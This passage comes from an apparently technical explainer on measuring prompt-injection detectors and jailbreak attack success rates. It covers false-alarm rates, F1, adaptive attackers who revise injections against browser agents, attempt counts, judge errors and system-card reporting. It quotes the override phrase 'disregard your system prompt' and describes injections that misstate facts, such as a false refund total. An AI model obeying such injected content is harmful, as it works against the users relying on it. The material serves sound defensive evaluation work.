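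Liu and colleagues also publish an "average" detection rate for each detector, calculated by pooling all the texts. PromptArmor's pooled rate is 27.7%, but the unweighted mean of its rates on the eight groups of text is 43.1%. The pooled rate is lower because 606 of the 991 texts belong to three groups in which PromptArmor detects almost nothing.

They then combined five detectors within each set and flagged an input if any of the five did. For images, this lowered the pooled evasion rate from 62% for GPT-4o alone to 50%, and raised the FPR from 0.2% to 13.8%. On clean screenshots, the five FPRs add up to 17.5% and the combined FPR was 16.8%, so the detectors hardly ever raised a false alarm on the same page. A single detector's any-format FPR might be further below the sum of its FPRs in each format, since one model is more likely to repeat its mistakes across formats. Requiring a majority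 of the five to agree removed every false alarm, but caught only 1% of the malicious images and 6% of the malicious texts.

Dividing a page into pieces raises its chance of a false alarm, just as adding formats does. The combined text detectors flag 2.5% of harmless comments, but the 120 pages in that group contain 806 comments, or nearly seven each. Assuming independent errors, Liu and colleagues estimate that 15.5% of harmless pages would contain at least one flagged comment. The assumption hardly matters here, because the 20 false alarms can affect at most 20 of the 120 pages, or 16.7%.

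### Attackers who revise the injection

All of these rates come from fixed attacks. To see what an attacker could achieve with feedback, Chen and colleagues took 1,024 tasks from BrowseSafe++ and ran seven agents on each. Whenever an injection failed, a language model revised it and tried again, up to 64 attempts in all. (How success rates depend on the number of attempts is a subject in itself.)

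| Agent | Original injection succeeds | Some version succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |

Results on the original injections poorly predict both the agents' final ranking and the final level of attack success. Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 tie for second place against the originals, with six successes each, but Kimi K2 finishes last after the injections are revised. The agents' weaknesses overlap heavily. Attackers succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 314 tasks, and on 284 of those they succeeded against all seven agents.

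These success rates measure how often agents obey an injection, so they can't be used as evasion rates. Across 15 models, in 74% of the cases where a model obeyed an injection, the same model had flagged the page when asked to classify it.

In a further experiment, the detector BrowseSafe-Guard screened Markdown pages for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and blocked 94.5% of those with the original injections, an evasion rate of 5.5%. An attacker allowed up to 64 attempts to revise the injection still reached the goal on 84.2% of tasks, compared with 93.6% without the detector. This attacker's evasion rate was at least 82.8%, the share of tasks on which the successful version had passed the detector. The detector raised the attacker's average number of attempts from 10 to 17 and lowered the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 97.9% to 91.2%.

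Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same with other detectors. Their attack, which received the detector's score after each try, succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four detectors they tested and 71% of the time against the fourth. One of the three was PromptGuard, which catches all the explicit EIA texts in Liu and colleagues' fixed set. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

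PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70% to 36% when Liu and colleagues rewrote the WASP posts by hand to remove explicit instructions. eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps* reports that the security firm Lasso claims to have got past an earlier BrowseSafe detector 36% of the time within hours, using standard techniques.

Some injections contain no instructions. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) give the example of a buyer in a refund dispute who submits evidence claiming that the authorised refund is $1,074.99, when the platform recorded $899.99. In their tests, a filter that removes suspected injections before the agent reads them removed 78% to 85% of the attacks that told the agent what outcome to pursue, but only 26% to 34% of those that misstated a fact or misinterpreted a figure. In BrowseSafe++, 96% of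 the injections are explicit in style, so a low evasion rate there is weak evidence that a detector would catch a false refund total.

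## PIDS-Bench: counting false alarms alongside missed attacks

A detector that flags everything has an evasion rate of zero under every rule for combining cells, so it would top any ranking based on evasion alone. Some released products come close to flagging everything. Liu (2026) compared fifteen prompt-injection detectors in *Passing the Test You Trained On* and left out two others because they flagged every harmless excerpt from software documentation.

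The FPR reported alongside an evasion rate should cover benign inputs that the detector could plausibly mistake for attacks. Shire and Kim built PIDS-Bench to measure false alarms and missed attacks at the same fixed thresholds.

### What F1 hides

F1, the score used for the detectors on BrowseSafe++, can also be written in counts. If $TP$ is the number of attacks caught, $FN$ the number missed and $FP$ the number of benign inputs flagged, then

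$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

Like ACER in face spoofing, F1 doesn't show which error a detector makes more often. Suppose a test has 100 attacks and 100 benign inputs. Detector X catches every attack but flags 22 benign inputs, while detector Y catches 82 attacks and flags no benign inputs. Both have an F1 of 0.90. With 1,000 benign inputs and the same error rates, X's F1 falls to 0.48 while Y's stays at 0.90. F1 therefore depends on the ratio of attacks to benign inputs in the test as well as on the detector.

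A useless detector can also get a high F1 score. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that a classifier with no information about its inputs gets its highest expected F1 by flagging all of them, however rare attacks are. If a share $b$ of the inputs are attacks, flagging everything gives an F1 of $2b/(1+b)$, or 0.67 when half are attacks. In PIDS-Bench's ordinary test data, where 2,070 of the 3,918 prompts are attacks, it gives 0.69. Two of the seven detectors that Shire and Kim tested score lower, at 0.54 and 0.57. On the screenshots in BrowseSafe++, Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 0.65, while flagging every page gives 0.67.

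### Seven detectors and five stress sets

Shire and Kim trained three of the seven detectors on the benchmark's training data. The TF-IDF model weights words and word pairs by how often they occur and feeds the result to a linear classifier. The other two, DistilBERT and DeBERTa, are small neural language models. The remaining four detectors are off-the-shelf products. ProtectAI's detector and DeBERTa-PI screen for prompt injection, while PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3-1B were built for broader safety purposes.

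Besides the ordinary test data, the benchmark has five fixed stress sets:

- 1,472 "hard-benign" prompts, which discuss security or resemble attacks but are harmless.
- 405 attacks with disguised characters.
- 2,000 prompts about medicine, law, finance and code, half of them attacks.
- 1,998 prompts in an unusual structure, such as wrapped in a data format or preceded by text that looks like a system instruction. Half are attacks.
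- 2,297 prompts for comparing six types of attack.

The hard-benign set combines 872 prompts that Shire and Kim selected by topic from public collections of conversations and instructions with 600 written for the benchmark. Two annotators checked a sample of 200 prompts and agreed in 199 cases on whether the prompt was benign. Mislabelled attacks are therefore far too rare to explain the false-alarm rates below.

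### Near-perfect F1 and a third of harmless prompts blocked

The table shows the three trained detectors at a threshold of 0.5. The figures for the neural models are means over five training runs. The last two rows show the same models after Shire and Kim added 419 harmless, security-related prompts to the training data.

| Detector | F1, ordinary data | FPR, public prompts | FPR, purpose-written prompts | FPR, whole hard-benign set |
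|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% | 40.9% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% | 47.0% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% | 38.3% |
| DistilBERT, extra training | 0.983 | 39.0% | 1.2% | 23.6% |
| DeBERTa, extra training | 0.989 | 31.0% | 0.1% | 18.4% |

DeBERTa flags only 1.2% of ordinary benign prompts but almost a third of the security-related ones from public collections. Evasion rates don't measure these false alarms. DeBERTa's highest evasion rate across the six attack types is 4.2%, so it would score well even on a worst-cell measure. Adding the 872 public prompts to the ordinary test data would lower its F1 only to about 0.93.

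The false alarms seem to come partly from vocabulary. The TF-IDF model gives an injection score of 0.717 to a request to explain why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky. A simple list of suspicious phrases, which Shire and Kim included for reference, catches only 3.5% of ordinary attacks but flags 22.9% of the hard-benign prompts.

The extra training halves DeBERTa's FPR on the whole hard-benign set, but nearly all of the gain comes from the purpose-written prompts, which resemble the added examples. The FPR on the public prompts barely changes. Like a pooled rate on attacks, the FPR for the whole set depends on the mix of prompts. PromptGuard 2 flags 10.2% of the public prompts and 22.3% of the purpose-written ones, while Llama Guard flags 23.7% and 9.7%. Public prompts make up 59% of the set, so PromptGuard 2 has the lower pooled FPR, 15.1% against 18.0%. If they had made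 up 40%, Llama Guard would have had the lower rate, 15.3% against 17.5%.

None of these figures predicts how often a detector will raise false alarms in use, because that depends on what share of harmless prompts concern security. If 2% do, and the public prompts are typical of them, DeBERTa's overall FPR is about 1.8%. At a security help desk where half do, it is about 16%.

When attacks are rare, most of a classifier's flags can be false alarms even if its false positive rate is low. At the thresholds Shire and Kim tuned on separate validation data, 89% of DeBERTa's flags are correct if one prompt in ten is an attack. If only one in a thousand is an attack, 7% of its flags are correct, and its F1 would be about 0.13 instead of 0.99.

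### Opposite failures on code and legal text

The results for specialised subjects show why both errors matter. Each subject has 250 attacks and 250 benign prompts.

| Subject | DistilBERT, evasion | DistilBERT, FPR | TF-IDF, evasion | TF-IDF, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Law | 0.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% | 25.2% |
| Finance | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Code | 56.5% | 2.9% | 8.4% | 0.4% |

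DistilBERT's recall falls to 0.435 on code, so more than half of the attacks get through, while its FPR stays low. On legal text the TF-IDF model still catches 96.8% of attacks, but it flags a quarter of the harmless prompts. A software company and a law firm would have opposite complaints about DistilBERT. Its F1 over all four subjects, 0.889, would tell neither of them what to expect. (Its rates on legal and code prompts vary a lot between training runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

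Structural changes mainly cause false alarms. DeBERTa flags 81% of the restructured benign prompts. Many would have been flagged anyway because they come from the hard-benign set, but the new formatting makes false alarms much more common. Disguised characters hardly help the attacker, since DeBERTa still catches 98.7% of the attacks that use them. However, it saw the same kinds of disguise in training, so this result is little evidence of how it would handle new ones.

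### A pass rule that no detector meets

Shire and Kim's joint pass rule requires a detector to have an F1 of at least 0.95 on ordinary data and an FPR of at most 0.10 on the public hard-benign prompts, both at the same threshold. They tried thresholds from 0 to 1 for each of the three trained detectors in all five training runs, and no detector passed in any run.

| Detector | Lowest FPR with F1 of at least 0.95, mean of five runs | Range over the runs |
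|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 22.6% | 15.0% to 31.1% |
| TF-IDF | 24.1% | same in every run |
| DistilBERT | 27.7% | 12.3% to 38.8% |

The search favours the detectors, since it picks the best threshold after the test results are known. Moving the threshold has little effect because DeBERTa's mistakes are rarely borderline. In one training run, the model gave 32% of the hard-benign prompts a score of at least 0.9 and 63% a score of at most 0.1.

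The off-the-shelf products fail too, for different reasons. At its default threshold, ProtectAI's detector flags only 8.3% of the public prompts, which is within the limit, but its F1 of 0.904 is too low. The rule gives no way to rank this failure against DeBERTa's. DeBERTa was also trained on the benchmark's own training data, while ProtectAI's detector wasn't, so Shire and Kim compare F1, recall and FPR only within each group of detectors.

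The result also covers only single prompts in English, so a detector might do better or worse on other languages or on attacks spread over several messages. The attacks are static, which limits what the recall figures can show but doesn't affect the false-alarm rates.

### Pass rules and weighted scores

A weighted score, the alternative to a pass rule, adds up the results, so a strength in one area can offset a weakness in another. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) ranks detectors by the plain average of three accuracies: on attacks, on ordinary benign inputs, and on NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, such as "ignore". The table shows six of the paper's results and adds the two trivial detectors.

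| Detector | Attacks caught | Ordinary benign inputs passed | NotInject prompts passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.1% | 90.8% | 86.7% | 85.5% |
| InjecGuard | 77.4% | 85.7% | 87.3% | 83.5% |
| LakeraGuard | 53.2% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 77.2% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 28.3% | 95.2% | 99.7% | 74.4% |
| *Flags nothing* | 0% | 100% | 100% | 66.7% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 48.6% | 86.2% | 56.6% | 63.8% |
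| PromptGuard | 97.1% | 26.8% | 0.9% | 41.6% |
| *Flags everything* | 100% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |

LlamaGuard3 misses 72% of attacks but has a respectable average because two of the three columns measure performance on benign inputs. For the same reason, having no detector scores higher than ProtectAIv2. If attacks carried half the weight, a detector that flags everything and one that flags nothing would both score 50%. No choice of weights can put both below 50%, because the first catches every attack and the second passes every benign input.

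If a detector must score at least 75% in every column, only GPT-4o and InjecGuard pass. Both trivial detectors fail, as do LlamaGuard3 and PromptGuard. At 80%, none pass. Like the weights, the limits are a choice, and a small change in them can have a large effect. In PIDS-Bench, one of DistilBERT's training runs would pass if the FPR limit were raised from 10% to 12.5%.

Despite this, certifiers set pass rules that limit both kinds of error. The FIDO Alliance limits both how many fakes are accepted and how many genuine users are rejected. Virus Bulletin's *VB100 for vendors* requires anti-malware products to detect at least 75% of malicious test cases with an FPR of at most 0.05%. These limits have changed over time. The overview of version 1.1 in Virus Bulletin's *VB100 methodology* describes a move from allowing no errors to allowing 0.5% of malware missed and 0.01% false positives. Because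 a product that detects 76% and one that detects 99.9% can both pass, the organisation also awards grades. According to Virus Bulletin's *VB100 FAQs*, an A+ requires 99.5% detection, while a product with 87.34% would get a C.

A weighted score is better when someone knows the costs and frequencies that the speech challenges' cost functions require. Without those figures, a limit on false alarms is easier to defend than a weight, because a company usually has some idea how many blocked customers it can tolerate.

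### Choosing the benign inputs

Any limit on false alarms depends on the benign inputs used to measure them. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) added a component to his detector and found no extra false alarms on 56 ordinary benign samples. On NotInject, the component caused ten extra false alarms, raising the false-positive rate from 0.9% to 3.8%.

NotInject can miss false alarms on the output of tools such as calendars and bank accounts, which AI agents read. InjecGuard correctly lets through 87% of NotInject's prompts. Liu tested PIGuard, which gives the same scores as InjecGuard, by replaying the correct tool calls from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. No attack was present, so every tool output was harmless. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of them, including a message that said only that a password had been updated. Since one flag can stop a task,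 PIGuard would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks. ProtectAI's second version flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of these tool outputs.

Holding the FPR at the same low level for every detector combines a limit with a ranking. Liu does this by comparing the share of attacks caught at an FPR of 1%. On attacked AgentDojo outputs, at default thresholds, PIGuard catches 73.1% and a general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-7B, catches 77.5%. They look similar, but PIGuard's FPR is 20.0% and Qwen's is 6.7%. With both held to 1%, Qwen catches 57.4% and PIGuard 2.1%. (Liu sets the thresholds on the same benign outputs used in the test, which flatters every detector somewhat.)

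The ranking at a fixed FPR still depends on the test data. PIGuard ranks first on BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and code, where it catches 95.1% of the attacks, but it ranks thirteenth of fifteen on AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs. Akinrele and Gowda (2026) also found in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* that the best detector changes with the test data. Neural language models led on ordinary data, but a simple word-based model remained competitive on a harder set with benign prompts that resemble attacks.

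## Attack success rates computed over different numbers of attempts

A language model that writes an answer picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a harmful request nine times and comply on the tenth. Its measured attack success rate (ASR) therefore depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, and published ASRs are based on anywhere from one attempt to several hundred. Repeating an attack doesn't help against a detector that scores its input, because the detector gives the same page the same score every time.

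### Repeated tries are extra cells

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The evaluator starts with a list of goals, such as harmful requests that the model should refuse, and treats each goal as one item. If the evaluator makes $K$ attempts at each goal, the results form a table with $K$ columns, just as they would with $K$ attack methods. The union rule counts a goal as achieved if any attempt succeeds.

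Suppose each try at goal $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, independently of the other tries. The expected ASR over $K$ tries at $N$ goals is

$$\text{ASR}_K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1 - (1-p_i)^K\right].$$

With one try, this rate is the average of the $p_i$. More tries can only raise it, by an amount that depends on how much the $p_i$ vary across goals. The table shows three invented models with the same single-try rate.

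| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on a fifth of the goals, 0% on the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% on half of the goals, 0% on the rest | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% on every goal | 20% | 89% | 100% |

The top and bottom rows show the extremes of $\text{ASR}_K$ for a given single-try rate. It is lowest when every goal either always or never succeeds, and highest when all goals have the same chance of success. Estimating $\text{ASR}_K$ by multiplying the chances of failure as if all goals were alike therefore gives an upper limit for repeats of the same attack, but not for different attack methods. The limit also doesn't hold if later tries improve on earlier ones, as the revised injections against browser agents did.

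The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. One model might always fail on 25% of goals and never on the rest, while another has an independent 5% chance of failing on each attempt at any goal. Their expected attack success rates are 25% and 5% with one attempt per goal, but 25% and about 40% with ten.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for an older model on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt at every goal independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The lower observed rate at a hundred suggests that the model resists some attacks almost every time.

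### What an ASR estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability of success. Four choices define that probability:

- the goals, and the wider population of goals that they represent
- the success criterion, which specifies what the model must do for an attack to count
- the conditions, such as the attacker's access to the model and the model's settings
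- the aggregation rule, which turns the outcomes of individual tries into a result for each goal.

Two ASRs can support a claim that one model is safer, or that one attack is stronger, if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each test measures its probability accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing mismatched probabilities to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be worthless.

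Their argument applies to red teaming that produces rates for comparison. Many red teams only want to find examples of bad behaviour, and a single success is enough for that. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) objects that the diagnosis is qualitative, and adds formulas for how much a test can establish when successes are rare.

### The best of 392 responses against one

The main case concerns jailbreaks, methods of getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared their jailbreak with an earlier one on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. The new jailbreak had an ASR of 0.89, and the earlier one had an ASR of 0.31.

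For the new jailbreak, they generated 392 responses to each request, eight at each of 49 model settings. A scoring program picked the most promising response, and a separate classifier judged whether it complied. For the earlier jailbreak, they ran a 500-step search for an effective attack on each request, then generated and judged one response.

If a request has a 1% chance of success per response, the chance of at least one success in 392 responses is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or 98%. A 0.56% chance per response on every request would be enough to produce an ASR of 0.89. The published figures therefore don't show which jailbreak is stronger. For a closer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest counting the earlier jailbreak as successful if at least one of 392 attack versions, taken from the 500 in its search, works. That would equalise the number of tries, though each try may still require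 more resources with one method than with the other.

Huang and colleagues had also concluded that some settings make a model more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues checked this by drawing 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests under each setting. One setting was temperature, which controls how random the responses are. On the 13B model, the single-response ASR stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the ASR over 49 responses rose steadily with temperature. At high temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but a larger number went from almost no chance of success to a small one, and 49 attempts turn a small chance into a large one. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the single-response ASR rose more clearly with temperature, so temperature itself also seems to matter for that model.

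The other case is a comparison by Chu and colleagues of 17 jailbreaks on eight models. A jailbreak counted as successful on a request if any of about 50 tries worked, but the baseline, the unmodified request, got only one response. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline's attack success rate was 0.31, the best jailbreak's was 0.88 ± 0.04, and most of the other jailbreaks scored below 0.6. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, the success rate was 0.83.

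They used a different judge from Chu and colleagues, so 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable either, although they expect the two judges to agree on most responses. The result still shows that a baseline with one try is too weak a comparison for a method with 50. They recommend that anyone who scores a new jailbreak over $K$ tries show that it beats simply repeating the request $K$ times.

### One name for several rules

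Papers often don't specify which aggregation rule they use, and their released code often omits the calculation. The table lists the main rules that Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish, alongside the measures used for detectors.

| Rule | What the evaluator reports | Corresponding measure |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | Share of goals achieved by a single response | Rate for one cell |
| Top 1 of $K$ responses | Share of goals achieved by at least one of $K$ responses to the same prompt | Union over tries |
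| Top 1 of several attack versions | Share of goals achieved by at least one version | Union over attack methods |
| Top 1 of several settings | Share of goals achieved under at least one setting of the model | Union over settings |
| Best 1 of several attack versions | Highest ASR of any one version used on all goals | Worst-cell rate |

Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for a union, while another well-known jailbreak paper uses it for the worst-cell rate. Under the last rule, an evaluator may also choose the best version using the same goals on which it is then scored. Some of that version's lead will then be luck, and testing it on new goals would give a fairer figure.

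Test conditions can matter as much as the aggregation rule. *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Cisco attacked 15 models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker reacts to each answer. Gemini 3 Pro's ASR rose from about 18% to 73% in conversations, and GPT-5.4's rose about ninefold to nearly 25%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite fell from a relatively high single-prompt ASR to about 8%, the lowest conversation ASR of the 15. Adding tries to a test can't lower a union, so this drop means the conversations can't be the single-prompt test with more tries. The two tests measure different things, and a buyer would have to know which resembles the attacks they expect. The model's settings are also test conditions, and switching on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut its conversation ASR roughly in half.

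### Requests that were never harmful

Even with matching rules, an ASR can mislead if its goals are badly chosen. Chu and colleagues reported an ASR of over 0.80 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on requests about political activities, and took this as evidence that the models break OpenAI's usage policy. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against the policy and judged that complying would clearly break it for one request, arguably for seven, and clearly not for two. Several requests asked only whether the model could do something. In such a test, a helpful answer to a harmless question counts as a successful attack, however many tries the attacker gets.

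For the same reason, they are wary of comparing ASRs across categories of harm. One category may contain easy requests and another hard ones, so a higher ASR for adult content than for hate speech doesn't show that the model is weaker on adult content. The comparison would make sense if both sets of requests came from real use of the model.

### Judges that err differently on different models

Somebody or something has to decide whether each response achieves the goal. This judge is usually a program, often another language model, and it makes mistakes. Let $\alpha$ be the true probability of success, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. For one response per goal, the expected ASR is

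$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally vulnerable, with $\alpha = 0.5$, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the expected ASRs are 0.46 and 0.60. The table works through the example for 100 responses from each system.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
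| Real successes that the judge recognises | 38 | 45 |
| Failures that the judge mistakes for successes | 8 | 15 |
| Correct judgements | 80 | 80 |
| **ASR** | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge's overall accuracy gives no warning of the problem. An evaluator who checks a sample of responses by hand can estimate $t$ and $f$ separately for each system and correct the ASR:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - f}{t - f}.$$

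This gives $(0.46 - 0.16)/(0.76 - 0.16) = 0.5$ for A and $(0.60 - 0.30)/(0.90 - 0.30) = 0.5$ for B. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors for each target model and, where relevant, each jailbreak, because some jailbreaks produce garbled responses that judges are more likely to misclassify.

Published results suggest that the choice of judge can reverse a ranking of models by attack success rate (ASR). In one set of results, the ASR was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

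### Small errors over many tries

A judge's false successes distort the ASR much more when it is computed over more attempts. Suppose a model never complies and the judge mistakes 1% of its refusals for successes. If the mistakes are independent, the ASR is 1% over one attempt, 39% over 50 and 98% over 392. Over 392 attempts, the judge's errors alone would therefore produce a higher ASR than the 0.89 in the comparison above.

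The successes a judge misses matter less as the number of attempts grows, because the judge has more chances to detect one. If each attempt at a goal has a 5% chance of success, and the judge detects 80% of successes and makes no other errors, the chance of recording at least one success in 100 attempts is 98.3%. The true chance of at least one success is 99.4%.

98% is the upper limit for an average error of 1%. A judge that makes the same mistake on the same few requests every time adds much less to the total. Huang and colleagues' procedure also somewhat limits the effect of the judge's errors, because the judge evaluates only the one response that the scoring program picked. But they trained the scoring program in the same way as the judge, so it may well pick the responses that the judge gets wrong. They found that their judge accepted some responses with no real text, and filtered those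 out.

The same doubt applies to the ASR of 0.83 for repeated requests. Chouldechova and colleagues generated those responses at a very high temperature, where a model is more likely to write nonsense. Over 50 tries, a difference of one percentage point between two judges' false-success rates could easily change the ASR by more than the gap between 0.83 and 0.88.

Checking by hand takes less work than it may seem, because a goal counts as achieved if even one success is real. The evaluator can check one apparent success per goal and look at others only if that one turns out to be false.

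### How a system card reports attempts

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes prompt injection results from external red teaming and from adaptive attackers on three surfaces: coding, computer use and browser use. A surface is broader than a carrier because surfaces differ in the agent's tasks and tools as well as in the format of what it reads.

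Gray Swan's external test compares models on the share of attacks that succeed within 15 attempts. The figure for Claude Opus 4.8 comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The other figures come from the card's text, as quoted in Schneier's (2026) *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
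| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

These rates are comparable because they come from the same benchmark and the same number of attempts. The card describes GPT-5.6 Sol as ten times as likely as Opus 5 to be compromised, but that ratio holds only for 15 attempts. Sol's single-attempt rate is 3.1%. If the attempts are independent repeats, Opus 5's rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts implies a single-attempt rate between 0.13% and 2.0%, so Sol could be from 1.6 to 23 times as vulnerable on one attempt.

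The card also compares Sol's attack success rate of 3.1% on one attempt with Opus 5's 2.0% within 15. This comparison is sound because Opus 5's rate on one attempt can't be higher than its rate within 15. The different numbers of attempts can only make Opus 5 look worse than it is.

On the browser surface, the ASR for Opus 5 was 0% in 129 scenarios. The tests behind the 0% and 2.0% rates use different tasks and attackers, so comparing them doesn't establish that Opus 5 is safer in a browser than elsewhere. An observed rate of zero also doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes that model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation it reports.

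Published figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, show that attack success varies with both the surface and the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, no attack succeeded in a coding environment in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the agent used a graphical interface with extended thinking, the attack success rate without safeguards was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% for 200. Safeguards reduced the rate for 200 attempts to 57.1%.

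The rise from 17.8% to 78.6% shows the effect of extra attempts, since the surface and the safeguards stay the same. The fall from 78.6% to 57.1% shows the effect of the safeguards at 200 attempts. The gap between 0% and 78.6% is harder to interpret. Coding tasks and graphical tasks can't be identical, so the gap may partly reflect how hard each set of attacks was to resist, although VentureBeat presents the two results as the same attack on different surfaces.

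The number of attempts can differ within one card. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 gives results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and for 1 and 200 attempts on coding and computer use. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives a single prompt-injection score, for attacks that arrive through connectors to other services. A buyer can't compare that score with Anthropic's figures for 100 or 200 attempts.

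Two tests with the same number of attempts may also use different denominators. In a post about its defences for browser agents, Anthropic reports an ASR of 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. The 1.4% is the share of attacks that succeeded, pooled across environments. If every environment received all 100 attempts, the attacker could have succeeded at least once in anywhere from 1.4% to 100% of the environments.

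A developer who records every attempt can remove most of these mismatches. Suppose the evaluator makes $n$ interchangeable attempts at a goal and $c$ of them succeed. The chance that a random selection of $K$ of those attempts includes at least one success is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{K} \Big/ \binom{n}{K}.$$

If five of 200 attempts at a goal succeed, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is 33%. Averaging this chance over all goals gives the attack success rate for 15 attempts, and the same method works for any number up to 200. An adaptive attacker's attempts aren't interchangeable, so the evaluator should instead count the goals achieved within the first 15. Both calculations let a reader compare two models on the same test when the published numbers of attempts differ, but neither makes a coding test comparable with a browser test.

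## Sampling error and unequal test mixes

Evaluators calculate all of these measures from a limited set of items, and another set would give somewhat different results. Larger tests reduce this random error but don't correct errors caused by how the evaluator divided the items among the cells.

### When pooling reverses a comparison

Suppose one laboratory tests detector A on 1,000 attacked inputs and another tests detector B on a different 1,000.

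| Detector | Emails that evade | Screenshots that evade | Pooled rate | Cell average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 100 (2%) | 360 of 900 (40%) | 36.2% | **21.0%** |
| B | 45 of 900 (5%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | **9.5%** | 27.5% |

Detector A has a lower evasion rate than B on both carriers, but its pooled rate is almost four times B's. This is because screenshots are much harder than emails for both detectors, and they make up 90% of A's test and 10% of B's.

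Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper, although Karl Pearson had pointed it out in 1899. Bonovas and Piovani (2023) give a well-known medical case in *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research*. Open surgery had a higher success rate than a keyhole procedure for both small kidney stones (93.1% against 86.7%) and large ones (73.0% against 68.8%). Over all patients, however, the keyhole procedure had the higher rate (82.6% against 78.0%), because most patients with small stones had the keyhole procedure and most with large stones had surgery.

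An evaluator can avoid an unequal test mix by running both detectors on the same items in each cell. If the tests are already over, the evaluator can apply the same stated weights to both detectors' cell rates. With 90% emails and 10% screenshots, A's weighted rate is 5.8% and B's is 9.5%. With the opposite mix, the rates are 36.2% and 45.5%. A detector with the lower rate in every cell also has the lower weighted rate whenever both detectors get the same weights. When each detector has the lower rate in some cells, the overall result depends on the weights, which near-copies of an attack can distort.

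Common weights don't correct for differences between the tests within a channel, or for sampling error. The email attacks in A's test may have been easier than those in B's. A's 2% also comes from only 100 emails, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, and A's lead over B on emails may be luck.

### Why the highest observed rate is too high

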